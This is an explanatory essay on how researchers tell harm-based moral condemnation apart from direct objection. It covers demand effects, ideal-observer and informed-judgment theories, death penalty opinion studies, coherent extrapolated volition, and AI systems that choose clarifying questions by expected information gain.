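The finding affects how researchers should write their corrections. A sympathetic portrait of Julie and Mark can make David look like Anna, but a dry table of outcomes is less likely to. If the table changed his belief but not his objection, he would still score the act at seven, and the researcher would correctly conclude that his objection was direct. To check that a text directly changes only beliefs about harm, the researcher could give it to one group and a purely moral argument to another, then compare the results. If both groups change in the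 same way, a fall in both belief in harm and condemnation is weak evidence that people had condemned the act for its harm.

### Trying to be a good subject

After reading the evidence, people may say what they believe the researcher hopes to hear, whatever they think themselves. Martin Orne made this problem famous in 1962. He had asked people to add up rows of random numbers, tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. He expected them to give up, but they kept going for hours. Orne concluded that people in experiments want to be good subjects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) explain his argument that participants look for clues in the recruitment material, the tasks and the researcher's behaviour, work out what the researcher expects, and try to provide it.

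A belief-correction probe gives participants plenty of clues about what the researcher expects. If a researcher asks how wrong an act of incest is, presents evidence that it did no harm, and asks again, almost anyone can see which answer would suggest that the evidence worked. Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston argued in 2021 that asking the same question before and after a treatment seldom distorts the results of survey experiments, but they relied on six experiments, all with fairly practised survey takers.

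Estimates of how much such clues matter vary widely. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately told participants what they expected to find or gave them similar cues. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the likely range for a new study ran from 0.89 in the expected direction to 0.46 in the opposite one. Because participants may resist the researchers' expectations as well as go along with them, demand effects can hide a real change of mind or make it look as if one occurred when it didn't.

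### Putting limits on the effect

Researchers can't observe what a participant would have said with no wish to please them. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose a way to estimate limits for it. The researcher tells one randomly chosen group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. If people who get the first message average a⁺ and those who get the second average a⁻, then their honest average, a, should lie between the two:

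a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

This works only if people generally go along with what the researcher says. The message must also be at least as informative as any hints already in the experiment. If people could already tell that the researcher wanted low answers, a weak message asking for high ones might not bring them back up to their honest answer.

A researcher can bound the effect of evidence by giving both messages to each group, informed and uninformed. Suppose uninformed people average 6.9 when told to expect low scores and 7.1 when told to expect high ones, while informed people average 5.4 and 5.6. The fall in condemnation is then between 6.9 − 5.6 = 1.3 and 7.1 − 5.4 = 1.7. If the evidence lowered the belief in harm from 0.7 to 0.4, and people reported that belief honestly, k is between 4.3 and 5.7. With a starting score of 7, the direct objection is between 3.0 and 4.0.

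de Quidt and colleagues tried their method on 11 standard tasks, with about 19,000 people online. In one task, the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to somebody else. The weak messages had the form "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give more, or less, than they normally would. These moved the two groups apart by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations. The strong messages told people they would be doing the researchers a favour by giving more or less, and produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations.

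Among 266 people who played the dictator game both with and without a message, de Quidt and colleagues found that 180 changed their giving in the requested direction and seven changed it in the opposite direction.

University of Kent students' ratings of the incest, corpse and steak stories had a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. With that spread, the weak messages would change answers by about a fifth of a point and the strong ones by about one point. In the example above, one-point gaps would put the uninformed group between 6.5 and 7.5 and the informed group between 5 and 6. The fall between the groups could then be from 0.5 to 2.5 points, and the direct objection from 1.2 to 5.8. The researcher could conclude little more than that both harm and direct objection play some part.

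Which figure is more realistic depends on how obvious the researcher's wishes are. De Quidt and colleagues think that even their weak messages are clearer than the hints in most experiments, so they regard 0.13 as the more relevant figure. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the later evidence and concludes that the possible impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

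### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested for demand effects more directly. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with over 12,000 people online and told some participants the hypothesis beforehand. One experiment tested whether Americans' support for attacking a country developing nuclear weapons depended on whether the country was a democracy. Another tested whether support for giving a man welfare depended on whether he was unlucky or lazy. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to the results.

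The researchers then offered some participants a bonus of 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect of the man's laziness by about five. The bonus had no detectable effect among people recruited through a commercial survey company. So some participants can produce the result a researcher wants, but they don't seem to do so without a reward.

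A less reassuring explanation is that many participants weren't paying enough attention to adjust their answers to fit the hypothesis. About a third of those who weren't told the hypothesis could pick it from a list minutes later. In the first two surveys, stating it outright raised this share by only 10 to 22 percentage points.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, by Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), partly answers this objection. Its 2,254 participants played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Those who read the hypothesis formed different beliefs about what the researchers expected, but their behaviour, judgments and attitudes were no different. The moral dilemma and the attitude exercise are closer to a belief-correction probe than anything in the earlier experiments.

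These tests all compare a treatment's effect with and without knowledge of the hypothesis, so they can miss a pressure that affects everyone equally. If informed and uninformed people all lower their scores by a point because they think the researcher wants tolerance, the estimate of k will still be right, but the estimate of direct objection will be a point too low.

### Face-to-face questions about taboos

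Nearly all the reassuring evidence comes from people answering questions alone, on a screen, about games, politics or policy. Mummolo and Peterson say that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues researchers give while talking to participants, and that online surveys remove these cues. They also accept that some topics may be more vulnerable to demand effects than the ones they studied. An interview about incest reintroduces these cues and also covers an embarrassing topic.

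An interviewer can influence participants even without arguing with them. De Quidt and colleagues cite an experiment in Sierra Leone by Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi, in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave in dictator games. Interviewers who do argue, like those who insisted to students that Julie and Mark had come to no harm, make it very clear which answer would end the argument.

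Interviews about a taboo are also open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, whatever the researcher's hypothesis. This could work in the opposite direction from a demand effect. Someone who has stopped objecting to incest may realise that the interviewer hopes to hear this, and still not want to say it to a stranger. An experiment in which people ignore the researcher's hypothesis doesn't measure how much they care what the researcher thinks of them.

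A researcher could measure both kinds of pressure by giving everyone the same evidence and randomly assigning them to answer either to an interviewer or privately on a tablet. If the answers differed, the private ones would probably be more honest. The researcher could also use the bounding method in the interviews, but would have to state an expectation strongly enough to outweigh any hints in the interviewer's tone and expression. Messages that strong may move people's answers by a point or more, which would make the limits on their direct objection too wide to be of much use.

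## Asking what people would judge if fully informed

A researcher who corrects Anna's beliefs one at a time can't be sure that she won't think of another harm. An informed-judgment probe avoids this problem by asking what she would judge if she knew all the facts. If she would still condemn Julie and Mark, her condemnation doesn't depend on ignorance of the facts.

This differs from asking her to suppose that nobody suffered. Full information replaces her guess about harm with the truth, which may be that such siblings sometimes suffer. If the real chance is 20 percent and she puts a weight of 10 on the harm, she will still score the act at 10 × 0.2 = 2, even though she has no direct objection to it. The probe therefore corrects her mistakes about harm, but her judgment can still depend on real harm. The researcher also still has to find out what she would believe once informed.

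Philosophers developed the idea of fully informed judgment to explain what makes an act wrong, or what a person has reason to want, without appealing to moral facts that exist regardless of what people feel. They were not primarily trying to measure anyone's condemnation.

### Firth, Brandt and Smith

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and is "omnipercipient", meaning he can picture every one of them vividly. He has no personal stake in the case and no special feelings about the people in it. He is also consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was wrong. He granted that any plausible description of such an observer is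 partly a description of God, as Ben-Moshe recounts in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*.

Firth's observer is nobody in particular, so his verdict on Julie and Mark wouldn't tell a researcher what Anna values. Richard Brandt, who had earlier done the fieldwork among the Hopi, developed a version that starts from the actual person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he asked which of a person's desires and aversions would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly calls relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate moment. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* quotes Brandt as excluding from the procedure the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Brandt called a desire or aversion rational if it would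 survive this treatment and irrational if it would not.

Brandt was mainly interested in intrinsic desires and aversions, which persist when the person puts all thought of the consequences out of mind. Ben's aversion to incest is intrinsic in this sense, so an intrinsic aversion is close to a direct objection. But Brandt then tests the aversion itself against the facts. Suppose Ben picked it up as a small boy from his mother's horror at a question he asked, and it fades once he has recalled this often and vividly enough. His condemnation then weakens with fuller information, even though it never rested on a belief about harm and he hasn't changed his mind about what happens to siblings who have sex.

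Other aversions form so early that no information can remove them, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because the craving of an alcoholic who knows exactly how drinking harms him would also count as rational. This is a strong objection to Brandt's use of the word "rational", but it matters less to a researcher, who wants to know whether Ben would still object if he knew the facts and can leave open whether he should.

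Michael Smith required more in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) sets out his conditions for being fully rational. Smith took most of them from Bernard Williams: the person must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes imagining the options properly. Smith added that the person must not be suffering from depression, apathy or anything similar, and must want their desires as a whole to be coherent and justified.

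People who try to make their views coherent can change a direct objection without learning any new fact. Clara might think that incest is wrong in itself and also that adults may do as they like in private if nobody suffers. To reconcile these views, she could give up either one.

Smith also argued that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires. If he was right, Anna and Ben would agree about Julie and Mark if both were fully rational, and their disagreement would only mean that one or both were not yet fully rational. Sobel saw little reason to expect this convergence. He accepted that differences of taste need not prevent it, since someone who hates spinach can agree that people who like it should eat it. But he borrowed a contrasting example from Allan Gibbard, whose opposition to cruelty did not depend on his tastes: he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy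 it. People disagree about which of their preferences are unconditional in this way, and Sobel could not see why full rationality would end that disagreement.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now accepts that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each weigh the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Smith could not say which of them had reasoned badly without already knowing what ideal reasoners agree on, which is what he had set out to prove. He still believes that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but his argument now starts from what it is to be an agent.

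### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel had already attacked the idea of full information itself in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994). He discusses the theory that a life is good for you to the extent that you would want it if you knew everything about it and its alternatives, and calls this approach unworkable. According to a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a coauthor, Sobel claimed that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has been a general for thirty years won't find out what it is like to be a monk who has never given an order.

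The informed judge might avoid this problem by forgetting each life before starting the next, then recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that the judge would then look back on those lives from a very different viewpoint than they had while living them, and might misjudge them. The process might also drive the judge insane.

Sobel had two further objections. A person's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed versions of that person, and their advice may conflict. An informed self who had known a much better life might also decide that the ordinary person was so limited that he or she would be better off dead.

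Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information might turn a person into someone whose opinion the original person has no reason to care about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. A fully informed version of her, acting as her adviser, would need empathy to grasp how the friends feel. But she may have no empathy herself, and may be as unmoved by the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate is by a chocolate-lover's. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference.

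Several writers reply by requiring less of the informed judge. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to knowing everything, and that Rosati might accept an account based on everything the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, argues that Sobel's argument gets much of its force from assuming that the judge must never make a mistake, and that a judge who may sometimes be wrong doesn't need complete information. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by including among people's present motives their ideals about who they want to be. Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's observer is too remote to bind or motivate anyone, and returns to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed and unbiased bystander whom people learn to imagine by judging others and noticing that others judge them.

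The replies work better for judging one act than for comparing whole lives. Anna can learn most of what matters about Julie and Mark without becoming either of them. But she may not fully understand how Julie feels a year later unless she comes to see the relationship somewhat as Julie does. If she does, she may no longer be judging it from her own point of view.

### When information changes the values too

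David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealize at all. People have a reason to keep a watch in working order because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Enoch was objecting to theories on which people's informed reactions make acts right or wrong, but his example also applies to measuring moral objections. Anna's direct objection, if she has one, exists before the researcher asks about it, and giving her information is useful only if it makes the objection easier to measure without changing it.

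Suppose Anna and Clara both first score the siblings' act at seven. Each then spends months getting to know people who have done the same thing, and both correctly conclude that the chance of harm is 10 percent. Anna has met someone who suffered badly, and the weight she puts on the harm has risen from 10 to 30. Clara has mostly met contented couples, and her direct objection has fallen from 4 to 2.

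| | Belief in harm | Score afterwards | Direct objection at the start | Researcher's estimate of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.7, then 0.1 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Clara | 0.3, then 0.1 | 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3 | 4 | 1.0 |

The formulas for a partial change of belief assume that values stay the same, so they estimate a larger direct objection for Anna, who had none, than for Clara. The estimates come out in the wrong order even though the researcher measured both women's beliefs perfectly and both women answered honestly.

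Brandt called for vivid, repeated imagining, which is the part of full information most likely to change what people care about. As a researcher gets closer to Brandt's ideal, Anna's answer therefore becomes better evidence of what she would value after reflection, but weaker evidence of why she condemns the act today.

### Justice Marshall and the death penalty

The nearest thing to a direct test of informed judgment is research on two predictions that Justice Thurgood Marshall made in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the case in which the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as the states then applied it. Researchers have been testing the predictions, which appear in his concurring opinion, ever since. As Clarke, Lambert and Whitt put them in *Executing the Innocent*, the predictions were that Americans know almost nothing about capital punishment, and that they would find it "shocking,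 unjust, and unacceptable" if they were fully informed about its purposes and drawbacks.

Marshall made an exception for people who want retribution for its own sake, because he thought evidence would have little effect on them. He didn't accept retribution alone as a constitutional reason for execution. Thomas (1977), in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, describes the retributive view as the belief that some behaviour is offensive enough for death to be appropriate, whatever else the punishment achieves. A retributivist therefore resembles Ben, and a supporter who cares only about deterrence resembles Anna.

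Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first well-known test. Their team interviewed 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, in 1975. Support for the death penalty fell after people received information, especially about whether the penalty works, but perhaps not by enough to leave a majority opposed. When the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976, Marshall cited the study in his dissent as confirmation of what he had said in *Furman*, though Vidmar and Sarat's own conclusion was closer to qualified support. A similar study in 1981, by Neil Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer, had only 39 participants, all student volunteers at a Canadian university.

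Clarke and colleagues ask how much information a person needs to count as fully informed. The Amherst interviews can't have supplied much, so later researchers used whole university courses on the death penalty. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991) found in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* that people generally knew little before the instruction, as Marshall had said. The evidence on whether informed people would oppose the death penalty was mixed. To the degree that support rested on retribution, knowledge did little to change it.

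A later study with almost the same title, *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, compared students in a death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class. Supporters who scored high on an index of retribution kept their opinions, as Marshall had predicted, but so did supporters who scored low. This makes it much harder to interpret why the retributivists didn't change their minds. If the reason was that their support rested on a value rather than on beliefs about deterrence, then the low scorers, who should have been more like Anna, ought to have changed theirs. The low scorers may have had reasons that the index didn't cover, such as wanting to stop a murderer from killing again. Or they may have learned the research findings well enough to pass a test on them without believing them.

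Other student samples have given different results. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, which studied 122 people from death penalty classes, linked greater knowledge to greater opposition and again reported qualified support. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) gave each of 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. Initial supporters showed no significant change, while initial opponents became less opposed. So some of the opponents' condemnation of executions seems to have depended on their beliefs about executions. Marshall and most researchers who tested his prediction had looked for such beliefs only among supporters.

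Clarke and colleagues instead gave people information about innocent people whom courts had sentenced to death. Support dropped at every point on the scale, including among those who had been most in favour. The researchers describe many of their participants only as likely retributivists, so the evidence that retributivists themselves changed is indirect. Such a change would make sense, though, since someone who wants murderers to die because they deserve it has good reason to care whether the prisoner is a murderer, even if deterrence is irrelevant to them. Marshall's exception for retributivists may therefore hold for facts about deterrence but not for facts about wrongful convictions. A researcher who tells retributivists only about deterrence and finds no change could wrongly conclude that their support doesn't depend on any belief.

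Even when opinions change, a course doesn't isolate the effect of correcting beliefs. Students who choose a class on the death penalty are unusual, they may want to please the teacher, and a semester will probably include moving stories of the condemned and their victims along with the statistics. When Bohm and his colleagues questioned former students again years later, they found that opinions had moved back towards where they began. The students may have forgotten the facts, or the course may have affected their feelings only for a time. This makes Sobel's worry about many informed selves a practical one, because a researcher has to decide whether the informed judgment is the one from the last week of class or the one from years later.

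### Deliberative polls and simulated opinion

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey. At the first national deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people discussed crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent.

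That question is about what prison achieves, so the answers show a change of belief. When a deliberative poll also records a change in what people want, the new belief may have caused it, but so may a weekend of listening to other participants. A researcher who treats the second survey as the public's informed opinion has to assume that good information and argument changed people's minds, rather than a confident participant or a slanted briefing. Treating it as what people valued all along also requires assuming that the discussions did not change their values. Fishkin does not need this second assumption, because he wants people to weigh competing values as well as facts.

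In 1998, Scott Althaus tried to estimate informed opinion from existing survey data, without giving people new information. American election surveys record people's policy preferences, their background, and how many questions about politics they can answer. Althaus used these to predict what each person would want if they knew as much as the best-informed people of the same background. Suppose that, among women over 60 without a degree, 70 percent of those who know little about politics favour the death penalty, compared with 50 percent of those who know a lot. The simulation would lower the figure for the whole group to 50 percent. Althaus found that simulated opinion often differed from the preferences people had reported.

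The method works only if knowledge explains the difference between the two groups of women. Those who follow politics closely may have been less inclined towards retribution all along. In that case, the simulation gives the others the better-informed women's values as well as their knowledge. Researchers can't detect this error from the surveys, because nobody was surveyed both before and after learning more.

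Martin Gilens pointed out another weakness in 2001, which is that someone can name the leaders of Congress and still be wrong about the crime rate. He gave randomly chosen survey respondents a single relevant fact, such as that crime had been falling or that foreign aid is a very small part of the federal budget. These facts reduced support for spending more on prisons and for cutting aid, especially among people who already knew the most about politics. So people counted as fully informed in a simulation may lack the facts that would change their minds.

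Random assignment removes the problem of who chooses to become informed, but Gilens's method can provide evidence about values only if information equivalence holds. One person who hears that crime is falling may conclude that prisons are working and want more of them, while another may conclude that the country has enough. Their preferences would then move in opposite directions because they drew different inferences, even if they valued safety equally.

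### Forecasting an informed judgment

Asking people to forecast what they would think if they were fully informed would be much easier than actually informing them. It also avoids the problem of information changing their values, because they aren't given any new information. But we can't distinguish Anna from Ben using a plain forecast.

Anna thinks harm is 70 percent likely. If she learned the whole truth, she would score the act at ten if it was harmful and at zero if it wasn't. By her own lights, the first is 70 percent likely, so the average score she should expect to give is

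0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Anna's average expected score is seven, which is the score she gives already. Ben also expects to say seven, because the facts about harm make no difference to him. Anyone who has consistent beliefs and expects to keep the same values will expect, on average, to give their current score, because if they expected the evidence to lower their estimate of harm, they would already have lowered it. If Anna reports her most likely verdict instead of the average, she will say ten and appear to object more strongly than Ben.

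Anna's and Ben's forecasts differ only if the researcher specifies what the information would show. When the researcher asks what they would think if the evidence showed no harm, Anna says zero and Ben says seven. But a question that specifies the evidence is a stipulation probe, like Ellsworth and Ross's question about deterrence.

Researchers who inform people, rather than asking them to forecast what they would judge if informed, can study beliefs that have really changed, but the information doesn't always change them. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and reported being surer of its original view after reading both.

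A mistaken prediction is hard to interpret even when the belief changes. Before a course on the death penalty, a student might predict that she would oppose executions if she learned that they deter nobody. If she comes to believe this during the course but still supports executions, she may have misjudged her own values, or the course may have changed them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some AI researchers have proposed that a very capable AI system should work out people's informed judgments and act on them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition, what he wants in a deeper sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

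Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI system should at first follow the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, which is roughly what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The system would act on these wishes where they agree.

Only the first of these conditions involves correcting beliefs. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the reason, much as David finds harm in whatever he already condemns. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a better person. The system therefore predicts what he would want if he hated Steve less, and leaves the killing out of his volition. Yudkowsky's proposal deliberately changes Fred's values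 in a direction Fred approves of. If applied to Ben, it might remove or strengthen his objection to incest, depending on the kind of person he wishes to be. Either way, the result would not measure what he objects to now.

Yudkowsky recognised that such predictions could go wrong. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person, "spread" for how unpredictable the wish is, and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself. The more there is of any of these, the more cautious the system should be, especially about imposing something positive rather than preventing a disaster. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the system should stop or call a programmer. He also thought that ordinary people should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

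The main criticism is that there may be no single answer to extrapolate. Sobel's objection about many informed selves applies to each individual, and Smith's two philosophers suggest that different people could reason well and still reach very different conclusions. For a single person, crazy88 and the coauthor suggest simulating many versions that developed along different paths, and letting some of them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. They argue that this avoids three of Sobel's four objections, though perhaps not the one about being better off dead. They add that an AI system needs only a reasonably accurate guide to what people value, whereas a philosopher's definition of value has to be right in every case. This is a fair reply to Sobel, but the outcome would still depend on which versions were chosen, and a parliament drawn at random might be full of versions whom the process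 had driven mad.

In a comment on that post, Yudkowsky describes a narrower procedure that is closer to what a researcher would want for Anna and Ben. An AI system models how a person makes decisions and separates the person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, from their beliefs about the world. It then replaces the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. For example, the procedure would find that someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, wants water.

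In the arithmetic of condemnation, this means keeping d and k and replacing p. Nobody has to persuade Anna, so there is no risk that vivid evidence will change what she cares about. But the system must identify d, k and p separately before it can replace one of them, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't infer them from behaviour alone. Yudkowsky presents the separation as a supposition, and adds that an accurate model of human decisions would be so messy that giving it unlimited knowledge would not be enough to extract coherent values from it.

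## AI systems that ask these questions

A value learner that can talk to people can ask them questions instead of inferring everything from their behaviour. It can ask Anna for her verdict on Julie and Mark, then ask how likely she thinks they are to suffer, and then choose the question that would best distinguish between the remaining explanations of her verdict. Psychologists have used all of these questions, but a survey usually asks everyone the same ones, whereas an AI system can choose each question based on the previous answer.

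### A conversation about Julie and Mark

Suppose an AI system tells Haidt's story to Nora, who says the siblings did wrong. Her condemnation may rest only on a harm belief, like Anna's, only on a direct objection, like Ben's, or on both, like Clara's. Based on conversations with other people, the system initially gives these explanations probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent.

The system asks Nora whether she thinks Julie or Mark will suffer. It estimates that 90 percent of people whose condemnation rests at least partly on a harm belief would say yes, as would 30 percent of those with only a direct objection, because some of them, like David, see harm in whatever they condemn. Nora says the siblings are sure to regret it. The system multiplies each probability by the corresponding chance of a yes, which gives 0.36, 0.06 and 0.36. It then divides each result by their total, 0.78, to get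 new probabilities of 46, 8 and 46 percent.

To choose its next question, the system can calculate the expected information gain of each candidate:

expected gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the explanation)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An answer as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an answer that is certain has zero. A good question is one whose answer the system can't predict now, but could predict if it knew Nora's reasons.

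| Question | Chance of "yes" if harm belief only | Chance of "yes" if direct objection or both | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it still be wrong if the law allowed it? | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Would you still call it wrong if you knew everything about what such acts do to people? | 70% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Would it still be wrong if neither of them could ever suffer from it? | 20% | 90% | 0.40 |

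The question about the law is useless here because people answer it the same way whatever their reasons. The question about full knowledge is little better, since people who expect harm also expect the facts to confirm it. The stipulation probe in the last row is the best of the three, but it can't distinguish Ben from Clara. The 20 percent allows for people who object only to harm but can't bring themselves to suppose there is none.

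The system asks this question, and Nora says she supposes it would be fine in that case. If the system treats her answer as honest, the probability that she has only a harm belief rises to 87 percent. But she may think the system wants a tolerant answer. If half of the people who would honestly say "still wrong" say the opposite to be agreeable, the probability rises only to 58 percent. If the system had allowed for this before asking, it would have calculated the question's value as 0.12 bits instead of 0.40.

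The AI therefore tries to make both answers equally easy to give. It says it can't tell whether Nora objects to incest itself or only to what it might do to the siblings, and that many people hold each view. Suppose that, when asked this way, 10 percent of people who object only because they believe incest is harmful would say they object to incest itself, compared with 70 percent of everyone else. Nora hesitates, then says that incest would be wrong even if nobody suffered.

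| After Nora says | Harm belief only | Direct objection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act was wrong | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| They will regret it | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| It would be fine without the harm (taken as sincere) | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| The same answer (allowing for politeness) | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| It would be wrong even so | 17% | 12% | 71% |

The last row starts from the probabilities that allow for politeness. If the system had taken the earlier answer as sincere, it would still rate a harm belief alone as the most likely explanation, at 49 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the share of people the system assumes answer out of politeness, and the figure of one half used here is invented. The calculation also assumes that Nora's answers are independent once her reasons are fixed. They may not be, because asking again hinted that her first answer was unsatisfactory,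 and she may have been agreeable both times.

### Teaching a system what to ask

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes the earliest system to look for morally important questions, though its aim was slightly different. It started from Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of acts. Delphi's verdict on offering someone a cup of coffee is favorable, but it should change if the person is a toddler. Pyatkin and colleagues wanted a system that would ask, "Who did you offer it to?"

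During training, the system wrote a question about a situation, and another model made up two answers, meant to support and to weaken the usual verdict respectively. Delphi then judged the situation with each answer added. The question earned a greater reward the further apart the two verdicts were. In tests, people could think of both a supporting and a weakening answer to 44 percent of the system's questions, compared with 37 percent of questions that simply asked why someone had acted as they did.

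A fact that changes a verdict doesn't necessarily reveal what the verdict rested on. "Why did you lie to your friend?" is a good question for someone judging the lie, because the answer might be "to save his life". But Anna, Ben and Clara would probably all judge the lie less harshly after hearing this. To find out how the bases of their verdicts differ, a system needs a question that the three would answer differently from one another, whether or not the answer would change anyone's verdict.

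In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people freely for five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. One topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. A participant said that stealing was fine to feed a starving child, but not when the thief could afford the bread and the shop was closed, because that would damage the store. It took only one question to learn of this concern about harm, which would not have been clear from the participant's verdict alone.

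The study had 388 participants across three topics, which also included recommending articles and checking email addresses. GPT-4 generally predicted people's answers better after questioning them than before. On the bread topic, though, the study was too small to show that questioning worked better than asking people to write a paragraph about their views. People were also unreliable when stating their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People may also misstate their moral rules, so a value learner should check general statements such as "only harm makes an act wrong" against particular cases.

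In that study, GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how much it could expect to learn from each. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) adds that calculation. It uses a language model to list possible explanations, propose questions and estimate how someone would answer each question if each explanation were true. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

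They illustrate this with a game in which the system has to guess a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an expected gain of 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has only 0.01, because the answer would be hard to guess even if the system knew who the person was. A system that looked only for unpredictable answers would rate the two questions about equally. Moral questions can easily have the same fault as the one about metal. Asking Nora whether Julie and Mark were "being true to themselves" would produce unpredictable answers and reveal very little about harm.

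In a series of such guessing games, the method succeeded 37 percentage points more often on average than telling the model to ask informative questions. With GPT-4o guessing celebrities, the success rate rose from 45 to 86 percent. When the model chose among the same candidate questions itself, it succeeded only 50 percent of the time. The method also improved film recommendations after five multiple-choice questions, but another language model played the 200 film-goers.

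Choudhury and colleagues found that language models often fail to use information from earlier answers and return to explanations that those answers contradict. Their system therefore discards any explanation that makes an earlier answer too unlikely and treats the rest as equally probable. This step works in a guessing game, where the answers are honest, but it would be risky in a conversation like Nora's. After a single polite answer from her, the system might have discarded every explanation that included a direct objection, and it could then have misread everything she said next.

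Later work has extended this approach to other tasks. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that chooses its questions by information gain, which makes it more likely to find the product a customer prefers. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate a program that always asks the most informative question. The skill did not transfer to a kind of task left out of the training, so training on puzzles is unlikely to teach a model how to question people about incest.

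A robot that explains its questions has also learned more from the answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and carefully keeps the mug away from the laptop, but pays little attention to how close the robot comes to people. The robot infers from the demonstrations which considerations the person neglected. It then shows two movements that differ mainly in their distance from people, says that it is unsure about this distance, and asks which movement is better. In simulations with few questions, a robot that asked about the neglected considerations was up to 30.8 percent better than a standard method at learning what the person wanted. In a study with real users, choosing questions this way and explaining them each helped.

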